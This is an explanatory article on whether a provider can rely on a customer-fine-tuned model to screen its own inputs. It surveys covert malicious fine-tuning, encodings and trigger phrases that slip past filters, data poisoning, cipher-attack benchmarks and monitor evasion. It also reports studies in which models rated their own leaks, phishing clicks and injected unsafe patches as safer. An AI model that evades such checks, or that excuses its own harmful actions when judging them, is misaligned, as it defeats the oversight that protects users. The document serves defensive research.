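# Using a customised AI model to check its own inputs

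## How models are customised and where their inputs are checked

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Some companies that own them (providers) let other businesses (customers) retrain a copy on their own examples, so that it writes in a house style or handles a specialised task. The provider usually keeps the retrained copy on its own computers and runs it for the customer. The provider is also responsible for checking how people use the copy, so it screens incoming requests and tries to block harmful ones, such as requests for help making a weapon.

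Retraining can make this screening harder, because a customer can teach a model a code that filters outside the model cannot decode. The retrained model can decode it, so the provider might use that model to decide which requests to block, an arrangement called a self-check. However, a hostile customer may have used the training examples to influence the model's verdicts too. How far a provider can rely on a self-check therefore depends on how customisation works and on what else the provider can inspect.

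### Fine-tuning and adapters

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101*, a beginner's guide from October 2026, defines fine-tuning as further training of an existing model on task-specific data, which changes the weights. The provider's original is the base model, and the fine-tuned version is a customised model.

The customer mainly supplies a file of examples, each pairing an input with the desired output. The sample file in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, which is for a sarcastic chatbot, pairs a question about the biggest ocean with the answer "The Pacific Ocean. It's not like it's a small pond or anything." During training, the provider's software adjusts the model's weights to make each desired output more probable. For pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), it tries to reduce the sum of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where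 p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the model's probability of output yᵢ after input xᵢ. The procedure is the same whatever the outputs contain, so a file that pairs coded requests with the verdict "harmless" trains the model to give that verdict, just as the sample file trains it to be sarcastic.

Customers need few examples to start fine-tuning a model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Microsoft warns that ten are too few to change a model's responses noticeably. That may be true for teaching a skill, but not for removing safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes an experiment in which training on ten explicitly harmful examples, at a cost of about $0.20, overrode many of the safety guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model.

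A provider can customise a model without changing the base model's weights. Microsoft uses a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The weights are stored in large tables of numbers, called matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the customised model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% of that. These small matrices make up the adapter. Since W never changes, the provider can recover the base model exactly by leaving out BA.

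One base model can also serve several customisations at once. Microsoft's *From fine-tuning to shared serving* (October 2026) gives the example of a customer-support adapter and a finance adapter that share one running copy of the base model, and the operator can replace or delete either without affecting the other. This setup is useful for checking because a provider can send the model the same request with the adapter on and with it off, and compare the results.

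### Four places to check

Suppose a software company wants a model that drafts replies to support tickets. It uploads 500 old tickets with the replies its staff wrote. The provider trains an adapter on them, and the company connects the customised model to its website, where its customers type questions. The provider can check the uploaded data, the finished model, each input and each output.

The data check comes before training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a 2025 page covering GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, describes an automatic scan for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the scan finds such material above a set severity, the training job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible. OpenAI scans training files too. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on its developer forum, a customer quotes a rejection notice about "too many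 examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". The customer says the data were clean and that OpenAI's public moderation model flagged none of the entries, even at a very strict threshold. The rejection may have been a false alarm, or the internal scan may detect something the public tool does not.

After training, the provider can test the model. OpenAI tests for 13 safety categories, including advice on illegal acts and instructions for self-harm, and blocks the model if it fails too many test examples in any category. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and withholds it if it gives harmful answers too often. Customers cannot change Microsoft's thresholds at either stage.

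These tests are sometimes wrong. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described repeating an earlier training run with the same data, settings and random seed. The earlier model had passed OpenAI's tests, but the new one failed. A reply announced an update to stop this happening again.

Missing harm is the more serious error, and it is easy to cause deliberately. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) assembled eight harmful customised models, all trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all eight evaded the existing defences. Some of them gave harmful answers only when a request was written in a particular code or contained a particular trigger phrase. A standard list of test questions in plain English contains neither, so such a model can pass the test and still give harmful answers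 to someone who knows the code or phrase.

During daily use, Microsoft applies default filters to inputs and outputs, which block hateful, violent, sexual or self-harm content with the severity threshold set to medium. It checks only inputs for attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, and only outputs for protected text and code. Customers can reconfigure these filters, but not the thresholds that apply before release. Microsoft trained and tested the text filters for the four harm categories in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. A code that one customer invented is presumably further from those eight languages than any other natural language is.

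OpenAI offers developers a free moderation tool, and its *Safety best practices* also mentions safety classifiers and monitoring that OpenAI applies itself. Only the classifiers and monitoring help against a hostile customer, who has no reason to turn on a voluntary filter.

A self-check would happen at the third of these places, where each input arrives, so it could block a harmful request before the model writes anything. Checking the output instead lets the provider see what the model produced, but if the conversation is encoded, the output will be encoded too.

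Cohere and OpenAI have been withdrawing fine-tuning services, while Microsoft has been adding them. Cohere deprecated fine-tuning on 15 September 2025, according to its *FAQs for Troubleshooting A Fine-Tuned Model*. OpenAI closed its self-serve platform to organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. Customised versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 go offline with their base models on 14 January 2027. Microsoft made a form of fine-tuning for GPT-5 generally available in May 2026, though with restricted access. Its shared adapters followed in October and are still in preview.

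### Who the customer may be

A provider that finds something wrong with a customised model does not thereby know whom it is dealing with.

A customer who intends misuse may pick training examples that weaken the model's safeguards or teach it a code, and later send harmful requests. Because the customer controls both the training examples and the requests, they can train the model to respond to the exact wording they plan to use.

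An honest customer may instead have collected data that somebody else poisoned. If the software company gathers old tickets from a public forum, an outsider could plant examples there that teach the model to behave differently whenever a certain phrase appears. The outsider could then type that phrase, which the company does not know, into the company's website like any other visitor. A small share of bad data may be enough. In one of the working attacks in Egler and colleagues' collection, only 1% of the examples in the dataset were adversarial. The customer in this case is a victim and has good reason to help the provider trace where the data came from. The outsider also has a harder job than a hostile customer, because they cannot choose the training settings and are not told if the provider rejects the model.

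A customer may also be careless, training the model on data nobody tampered with but never testing how the training affected its safeguards. Stanford HAI reports that training on even popular, harmless datasets made models answer harmful requests more often. The resulting model may judge badly, but nobody has deliberately made it misjudge a particular kind of request.

### What each side controls

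The customer chooses the data and some of the training settings. On Microsoft's service these include the batch size (how many examples go into each adjustment of the weights), the learning rate (how large each adjustment is) and the number of passes through the data. The customer can also further train an OpenAI model it has already customised. Once the model is in service, the customer decides what requests to send it.

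The provider holds the weights, so it can run the model in private, as often as it likes, and read the numbers the model computes along the way. Microsoft, for instance, does not let customers download a fine-tuned model that it serves through its serverless option. The provider can also keep logs, within the limits of its privacy promises (Microsoft promises to keep only the final verdict from its pre-release tests), and mix safety examples into the training data. It writes the questions for any self-check, so a hostile customer has to choose training data without knowing how those questions will be worded. But OpenAI and Microsoft both report which categories a rejected job failed in, and a patient attacker can use those reports to adjust the next attempt.

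These checks depend on the provider running the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and a user who runs such a model on their own hardware can delete the filter, skip the self-check or retrain the model to ignore it. No provider sees the requests or can refuse them. Stanford HAI argues that fine-tuning services bring the risk of closed models much closer to that of open ones. This fairly describes what a customised model can be made to do, but the provider of a closed model can still inspect and refuse each request.

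Whoever operates the copy of a model can check it. Microsoft's shared adapters use open models, including Qwen and GPT-OSS, but run on Microsoft's machines, so Microsoft can check them. A company that hosts an open model for its own staff can do the same. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduces a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper on evaluations and controls for such companies.

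### Judges and how to measure them

A judge is any model or classifier that decides whether to allow an input. A trusted judge is one whose training the customer could not influence, such as the unmodified base model. It may still miss 40 of 100 coded requests, but the customer did not train it to miss them, although a determined customer may search for such misses. An untrusted judge is one whose training the customer could influence, whether or not anyone corrupted it. If a customised model catches 95 of 100 test requests, the provider cannot assume that it will catch 95 of the customer's next 100, which may contain a trigger phrase that the test lacked. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) compares both sorts of judge on a common benchmark and notes that the customer can design the training data to undermine an untrusted one.

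Three measures describe how well a judge performs:

- The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that the judge flags. A judge that flags 90 of 100 harmful requests has a detection rate of 90%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. A judge that flags 20 of 1,000 harmless requests has a false-alarm rate of 2%.
- AUROC is the chance that the judge scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If harmful items score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and harmless ones 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

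Small false-alarm rates matter because most traffic is harmless. If a model receives a million requests a day and 100 are harmful, a judge with the rates above catches 90 of those but also stops about 20,000 harmless ones.

AUROC summarises a judge's performance over all possible thresholds, but a provider has to pick one, and a judge with a higher AUROC can do worse at that threshold. Egler and colleagues built an AI agent to judge whole customised models. It examined the training data and the finished model and gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10. It carried out 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. With all its tools, the agent had an AUROC of 0.811 and detected 56.2% of the harmful models at a 1% false-alarm rate. With a smaller set of tools, its AUROC was higher, at 0.865, but it detected only 47.7% at the same false-alarm rate. The full set therefore seems better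 for a provider willing to accept a 1% false-alarm rate, but 1% of 100 harmless audits is a single audit. At a false-alarm rate of zero, the full set detected only 6.2% of the harmful models, while the smaller set detected 45.3%.

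## Why the customised model may understand inputs that other judges cannot

A judge can only assess a request it understands, whatever threshold the provider chooses. An outside judge may recognise every word of a request but miss what the words mean to the customer, or it may be unable to decode the text at all. How much better the customised model can understand such requests depends on what it learned from the customer's data.

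### Jargon and local meanings

Suppose the software company that trained a model on 500 of its old support tickets calls abandoned test accounts "orphans". If a user submits a ticket asking how to kill all the orphans by Friday, an outside filter might block it, although the user only wants to delete some accounts. The tickets used to train the company's model probably included the term.

Real company shorthand can be just as hard to understand. *X-SYNTH* (2026) describes a salesperson who received an email with the subject "Create FZ for PO". Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, followed the rest of the exchange but could not interpret FZ or PO, and concluded that there was no new business to record. A system that also drew on 47 of the salesperson's earlier interactions worked out that FZ meant "Formal Zone", the sales platform's term for filing a new opportunity.

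Claude noticed that it did not know the abbreviations, but models often fail to notice when a familiar word has a special meaning. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on a definition given elsewhere in a document. One contract used "Trademarks" to mean only the names in an attached list, so a duty to report misuse of the Trademarks did not cover a similar name that was not on the list. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra got this question wrong without the definition and right with it. On questions about an invented business vocabulary, GPT-6-astra got 36.5% wrong when a common word was redefined, 12.7% when the word was made up and 4.2% when the word kept its usual meaning.

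Asking the judge to rate its confidence does not help much. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 such questions wrong, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. For redefined common words, its stated confidence was slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.463). A provider therefore cannot rely on an outside judge to escalate the requests it has misread.

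The outside judge mostly lacks information. When Wu and Xiao supplied the definitions, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 69.9% to 96.6%. When DeepSeek wrote its own definitions from general knowledge, its accuracy reached only 70.8%. An honest customer could therefore make the outside judge far more useful by supplying a glossary, but a hostile customer would leave out the important entries. In real contracts, the definitions fixed only about half of the errors.

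Fine-tuning can supply the same information through examples. In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, GPT-4o mini was trained to assign standard codes to diagnoses. On diagnoses that contained abbreviations, its share of exactly correct codes rose from 3.55% to 93.06% after one round of training and to 95.57% after a second. Much of that gain probably came from learning the codes, since the untrained model did equally badly on diagnoses with typing errors. On notes that listed several conditions, the model scored only 10.9% after the first round but 94.07% after the second. *Bridging the Terminology Gap* (2026) also reports more precise terminology in translation after training on a corpus of 5 million examples that included company terms.

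Closed communities have their own vocabularies, and model developers often remove toxic text from training data, so general models may have seen little of this language. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) studied the language of two extremist forums. Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of one forum's terms without context, and 90.3% when it saw ten posts that used each term. Further training on forum posts also made a smaller model better at detecting radical content. But posts from an unrelated ideology helped too, so learning one group's terms can't explain all of the improvement.

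Training a model in a field does not guarantee that it will understand the field's language better. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared a general Llama model with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The medical model picked the right definition of a term from five options 74.1% of the time and the general model 76.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When asked whether a term was jargon, the medical model was right 53.1% of the time and the general model 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Of the 368 terms that only the medical model got wrong, 367 were ordinary terms that it mistook for jargon. A provider should therefore test whether a customised model understands the customer's language better than the base model does.

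### Private encodings

An encoding is meant to keep outsiders from understanding, unlike jargon, which is hard for them because they lack the background. For *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected 7,744 Chinese-language reviews from Google Maps, 900 of which used coded language, such as the phrase in the title, to disguise complaints. They told several models what to look for and gave them examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92% of the coded reviews, but about a third of the reviews it flagged were not coded. Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, found 43%. Noticing a code is also easier than working out what it means.

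Many people share these codes, and examples are on the public web. A private encoding may be shared by only one customer and one model, so an outside judge has much less information for decoding it. In *Rashid* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.1 to guess the language of a scrambled text, work out how it was scrambled and then recover the original. The recovered text was close to random even when the model guessed the language correctly. The test was demanding because both the language and the scrambling were unknown, and newer models may do better.

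The customised model has already learned the encoding, so it does not have to break it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's activations) separated encoded harmful text from harmless text with an AUROC of about 0.60 on the base model, and of up to 0.99 once an adapter had taught the model the encoding. The researchers did not retrain the probe, so the improvement came from what the model had learned.

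The idea of using this knowledge for checking goes back to *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The paper reported that a customised GPT-4 flagged 99.2% of its own encoded harmful outputs, while the standard GPT-4 flagged 4.2%. A judge that flags nearly everything would also have a high detection rate, but on another set of encoded outputs, the customised model's verdicts matched the standard model's verdicts on the decoded text 95% of the time. Halawi and colleagues still warned that the method could give "a false sense of security", because it relies on a model that may be compromised.

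### The self-check step by step

NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, sets out a procedure that a provider could apply to a customised model:

1. A user's message arrives, and the software holds it back before the model answers.
2. The software inserts the message into a prompt that the operator has written and sends this to the model. The simplest sample prompt asks whether the message would lead a language model to break moderation policies, and requests a yes or a no.
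3. The model replies, and the software reads "yes" as a verdict to block and "no" as a verdict to allow.
4. If the verdict is "no", the software passes the original message to the model as an ordinary request. If it is "yes", the user receives a fixed refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that."

The model processes an allowed message twice, first to judge it and then to answer it. For a self-check by a customised model, the provider leaves the adapter on both times. If the adapter were off during judging, the judge would be the base model, which may not be able to read the message.

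Checks like this are common. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a page of developer documentation from April 2026, describes the chatbot's guardrails as "another call to the LLM". NVIDIA's *Configuration Structure* describes a service in which the self-check uses whichever main model is handling the request. A customised model therefore judges the requests sent to it unless the operator sets up another model to do so.

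The wording of the question affects what the verdict means. A longer sample prompt from NVIDIA lists ten grounds for blocking a message, including that it contains "garbled language". Under that rule, a model can block an encoded message without understanding it. The rule would also block harmless text that looks garbled, such as a string of product codes. Another rule, against messages that contain code, would block many of the software company's support tickets.

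The software also needs a rule for unclear answers. By default, the service in *Configuration Structure* allows the model three tokens (words or pieces of words) for its verdict, and blocks the message if the answer contains no recognisable yes or no. The service might therefore block harmless messages when the model has been trained to answer everything with sarcasm.

NVIDIA recommends a dedicated safety model instead of a self-check for production use. This is sensible advice for plain text, since such a model specialises in judging and the customer has not altered it. But it was not trained on the customer's data, so it may misread the customer's jargon and encodings, as any other outside judge may.

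### Measuring what an outside reader misses

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the advantage of a reader who knows how a message is encoded. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The paper compares an informed reader with an uninformed reader of similar ability, called the Sentinel. Each reader answers the same question with and without the message, and the improvement in its answers measures how much usable information the message gave that reader.

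Let X be the question, Z the message and Y the correct answer. U(Y | X) is the best average score a reader can achieve from the question alone, and U(Y | X, Z) is the best it can achieve with the message as well. The usable information is

I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X).

The gap between the two readers is

Δ = I(informed) − I(uninformed).

Dividing Δ by I(informed) gives the normalised gap, the share of the informed reader's usable information that the uninformed reader misses.

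In a self-check, the model judges whether a request is harmful, and its score can be the share of verdicts it gets right. Suppose half of the requests in a test are harmful, so that either judge would score 50% without reading them. If the customised model scores 95% after reading them and an outside judge scores 60%, reading the requests adds 45 percentage points to the customised model's score and 10 to the outside judge's. The gap is 35 points, and dividing it by the customised model's 45-point gain gives a normalised gap of about 0.78.

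Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models that tracked a coin through a series of flips. One model wrote its notes in private codewords, such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The notes raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. They raised the accuracy of a model that had learned none of the codewords by only about 4 points, which gives a normalised gap of 0.92. A model that had learned some of the codewords gained 37 points, and the gap fell to 0.29.

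In a more realistic test, the researchers customised GPT-4.1 to write its notes in an encoding and measured how well different models could recover a secret from those notes. The gap between the customised model and outside readers widened as training increased from 2,000 to 6,000 examples. It was smaller for outside readers based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help with decoding, or that GPT-5's stricter guardrails interfered. If shared tendencies explain the difference, a customised model's own base model might be a better outside judge than a stronger model from another family.

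An outside judge can also narrow the gap by reasoning for longer. In the coin task, uninformed models that used more reasoning tokens worked out the codewords more often and made better use of the notes. A provider that finds a large gap could therefore try letting the outside judge reason more before turning to the customised model.

How well outside readers do also depends on the question. One of the encodings left numbers unchanged, so outside readers could still use the encoded notes to solve maths problems, but they had much more trouble detecting when the notes mentioned that the writer was being tested. A provider that wants to screen for harm therefore has to measure the gap between the customised model and other judges on harm, using examples with known answers.

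A weakness of the measure for self-checks is that it relies on the informed reader's answers to estimate what that reader can extract from the text. A model that deliberately answers badly therefore makes the gap look smaller than it is. A small gap may mean that the outside judge reads the text just as well, or that the customised model is not using what it can read. A less capable outside reader can also produce a large gap when nobody has hidden anything. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several outside readers to catch this second error.

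### Four judges on the same benchmark

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduces the CIFR benchmark, which compares a self-check with three other judges. The benchmark uses many customised versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Six main customisations were harmless and covered areas including general question answering, protein science and imitation of a stronger model's answers. A further 57 each covered one exam subject. Seven other customisations were harmful, and each of these models could answer harmful requests written in a different private encoding. Five of the encodings look scrambled, while the other two look like ordinary text.

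The choice of model and encodings favours judges that rely on the customised model's understanding. The researchers chose a large model because smaller ones, including the 8B version of Llama 3.1, reasoned poorly in encoded text. They also dropped two encodings in which the customised model could not produce harmful answers. CIFR therefore provides little evidence about models that have only partly learned an encoding. Such a model might misread a request when judging it but still give a partly useful answer.

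The four judges were:

- OpenAI's moderation classifier
- a frontier model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet from October 2024, with a prompt that asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe
- the self-check, in which each customised model received a similar prompt about its own inputs
- a probe that read the customised model's activations

The researchers tested the harmful customisations only on encoded harmful requests, so a judge's score for these is its detection rate. They tested the harmless customisations on a mix of prompts for the intended task and plain-language harmful requests, so the score for these is the share of correct verdicts, which does not separate missed harm from false alarms.

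| Judge | Ordinary-looking encoding A | Ordinary-looking encoding B | Five scrambled encodings | Harmless customisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.659–0.998 |
| Frontier model | 0.458 | 0.807 | 1.000 | 0.830–0.997 |
| Self-check | 0.874 | 0.885 | 0.997–0.999 | 0.860–0.999 |
| Probe | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.968–1.000 | 0.996–1.000 |

The moderation classifier missed almost all the harmful content in each of the seven encodings. It checks the text as written, so it cannot recognise harmful content that has been encoded.

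The self-check has a much larger advantage over the frontier model when the encoded text looks ordinary, as in encoding A. Out of 1,000 harmful requests in that encoding, the frontier model would miss 542 and the self-check 126. In encoding B, the frontier model would miss 193 and the self-check 115. The frontier model is two years old, and a current one might do better on both encodings.

The frontier model caught every request in the scrambled encodings, slightly more than the self-check did. The researchers had told both prompted judges to reject encrypted messages, so the frontier model did not need to understand the requests. A judge that blocked all strange-looking text would also score 1.000 here.

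CIFR contains no harmless requests in the same encodings, which would have shown whether the judges were reacting to the content or to the encoding. It also does not define harmless use of a harmful customisation. Even the results for encodings A and B therefore cannot establish whether the customised model read each request and recognised it as harmful, or recognised an encoding from its training and followed the instruction to reject it. Rejecting requests because of their encoding would still be useful against a hostile customer, but the self-check might then block all traffic from an honest customer with a harmless private notation.

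The two prompts also differed in ways that could affect the scores. The frontier model had to answer in a single word and to choose "unsafe" if it had any doubt. The customised model wrote an analysis before its verdict and had no such instruction about doubt. Reasoning first may have helped the self-check on the ordinary-looking encodings, while the instruction about doubt should have pushed the frontier model towards flagging more. The customised model's understanding of the encoding probably explains much of the 0.416 difference on encoding A, because that difference is so large, but the 0.078 difference on encoding B is less convincing evidence of such understanding.

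The probe did better than the self-check on both ordinary-looking encodings, although it too depends on the customised model's ability to read them. It had an advantage over the prompted judges because the researchers had trained it on labelled examples, including some in encoding A. Encoding B was new to it, but it still caught 99.3% of those requests. So the model's activations seem to contain information about harm that its verdicts do not always reflect, even when nobody has tried to corrupt them.

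The harmful customisations in CIFR taught models to answer harmful requests in an encoding, but none taught a model to give false verdicts on those requests. The researchers also did not test attacks designed to get past the probe. The self-check's scores of 0.874 and 0.885 therefore measure how well a customised model can judge encoded requests when it has not been trained to misjudge them. A hostile customer who expects a self-check has good reason to train the model to defeat it.

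## How models misjudge material when checking themselves

A self-check can fail even when nobody has trained the model to defeat it. Most of the evidence comes from models reviewing their own work, such as code they have just written. Researchers have found several kinds of error in these reviews. Most make the model's work look better than it is, so they are easy to confuse, but they have different causes, and only some can affect the screening of a user's request.

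### Self-attribution bias

Suppose a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands, has written a patch, and its operator wants the same model to check it. The operator can paste the patch into a new conversation or ask a follow-up question in the old one. The follow-up takes less computation because the software can reuse some from the existing conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this choice affects the verdict. They use the term self-attribution bias for a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model itself took it.

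They showed models the same action in three ways:

- **Fresh context:** the action appears in a user's message in a new conversation.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.
- **Previous turn:** the action appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, the models wrote patches for real software problems and rated their correctness from 0 to 10, and the researchers ran the software's own tests to see which patches worked. In another, the researchers planted comments in the code, disguised as notes from its maintainers, that contained requests for something unsafe, such as an insecure command. They kept only the patches where the model had complied, then asked it to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch. The computer-use tasks included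 200 prepared situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails, and a simulated office in which an email assistant could leak confidential documents.

In a fresh context, the model's correctness ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when the model rated it in the same turn. At 0.89, the model ranks a random pair of one working and one failing patch wrongly about 11% of the time, compared with 1% in a fresh context. The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. Adding a point to every rating would not have changed it.

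In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented an injected instruction when the patch was presented as their own. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context but 0 when it appeared as the model's own action. Large shifts towards a higher risk rating when the action was its own were five to ten times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a 2025 workshop version, reported that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

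Simply telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues found that average ratings on a ten-point scale typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labels affected ratings in all ten models they tested. Their models rated sets of story elements from 1 to 7, averaging about 4.9 when the prompt called a set "your own selection" and about 4.5 when it credited "another language model", whoever had really chosen it. The two studies are compatible, because this shift of 0.4 is about as small as the half-point that Khullar and colleagues treat as minor. Placing the action in the model's own turn can move a rating much further than a label does.

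The bias was usually strongest when a model rated text it had actually written. It often disappeared when the researchers put another model's code into the judge's earlier turn, although ratings in the prepared computer-use situations still shifted. Developers who test a judge on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well it will check its own work. Khullar and colleagues illustrate this with an AUROC of 0.99 for ratings of another model's code and 0.89 for ratings of a model's own. However, in their plot GPT-5 wrote all the code, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each rated it, so some of the gap may reflect a difference between the two judges. Better evidence comes from their comparison of many pairs of models, where the largest shifts mostly occurred when a model rated its own patches.

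Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating risky code did not consistently reduce the bias. The researchers did not test long agent sessions, and in the computer-use tasks they left out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action. Those models were probably not being lenient, so leaving them out may make the bias look larger. The effect resembles collusion, in which a judge recognises something harmful and reports it as acceptable, but nothing in the study suggests that the models intended to mislead anyone.

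### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answer over other models' answers. It is harder to measure than self-attribution bias because its tests usually ask the judge to choose between different texts, while tests of self-attribution bias show the judge the same text in different positions. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and a model that got a question wrong may also be bad at recognising the right answer, whoever wrote it.

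Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this second problem. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with a similarly bad one from another model and measured again. If s(own) and s(other) are the two probabilities, the self-preference effect is

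Δ = s(own) − s(other).

Qwen2.5 72B, for example, voted for its own wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions with an average probability of 62.0%. It would have voted for another model's wrong answers about 43% of the time, a difference of 19.3 percentage points, so only about a third of the apparent self-preference depended on who wrote the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probability was 35.5% and the difference only 0.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

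Later results are mixed. Chae and colleagues found no general self-preference when they hid who had chosen the story elements and controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The effect remained for seven of the eight judges when the researchers removed the scoring criteria. Revealing who had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding the author's identity would be a poor remedy.

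The medical judges may have favoured answers that matched their own beliefs. A model that is wrong about a drug dose will probably put the wrong dose in its answer and then mark that answer as correct. A judge has fewer facts to be wrong about when it assesses the choice of story elements. The medical judges also favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as they favoured their own. A provider that uses the base model to judge a customised model's work may therefore keep some of the same bias.

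### Self-recognition and the redaction remedy

One explanation for self-preference is that judges recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) fine-tuned models to recognise their own summaries and found that self-preference rose as recognition improved. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine judges to identify their own outputs. Self-preference was stronger for the outputs they recognised, and on a coding benchmark it reached a ratio of 1.88, where 1 would mean no self-preference. This correlation doesn't establish that recognition causes self-preference, since a judge may be more likely to claim an output it already agrees with.

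Roytburg and colleagues also applied their control to the 2024 summary tasks. On one set of news articles, GPT-4 voted for its own worse summary with a probability of 49.2%, almost 18 percentage points lower than for other models' worse summaries. GPT-4 therefore showed no bias towards its own bad summaries in that test. The control does not explain why self-preference rose when the 2024 researchers trained models to recognise themselves, so that experiment is still the best evidence that recognition can cause the bias.

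If models favour their own answers because they recognise them, disguising those answers should help. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this with reading-comprehension questions that had known answers. Each model compared its own answer, with a short explanation, to another model's. They then replaced two words in the model's own answer with synonyms. Models recognised their own answers less often and were less likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong. When the test also included cases where the model's own answer was right, accuracy rose for six of nine models.

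Self-preference increased when the researchers disguised the answers more thoroughly, by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer so that both were in the judge's own style. They suggest that a judge that cannot use style to tell the answers apart favours the one it agrees with. Redaction cannot fix this, because the judge still agrees with the same answer after the wording changes.

The redaction experiment may also have overstated the bias. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same kind of comparison, two of three judges were less likely to vote for their own wrong answers than for other models'. The third, Llama 4 Scout, still favoured its own by 6.5 points. Redaction is also hard to apply to a private encoding, because a provider that cannot read a message does not know which words are synonyms.

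### The self-correction blind spot

A model may correct an error in a user's message but leave the same error alone in its own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, calls this the self-correction blind spot. The test used errors such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui put each error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, let the model continue, and checked whether it reached the right answer. The blind spot is

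B = 1 − P(own) / P(user),

where P(own) is the share of right answers when the error is in the model's reply and P(user) is the share when it is in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 of the same 100 in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without a reasoning mode was 64.5%. They had the knowledge to fix many of the errors but did not use it.

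Tests with planted errors make the effect look more important than it is in practice. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had actually made as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They usually missed the mistake whether it was presented as their own or as a user's. They may not have known the right answer, in which case presenting the mistake as a user's could not help.

The blind spot is also small or absent in reasoning models. In models without a reasoning mode, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Self-attribution bias, by contrast, persisted in reasoning models, possibly because the blind spot comes from a failure to start checking, whereas a model asked to rate its own patch is already checking it.

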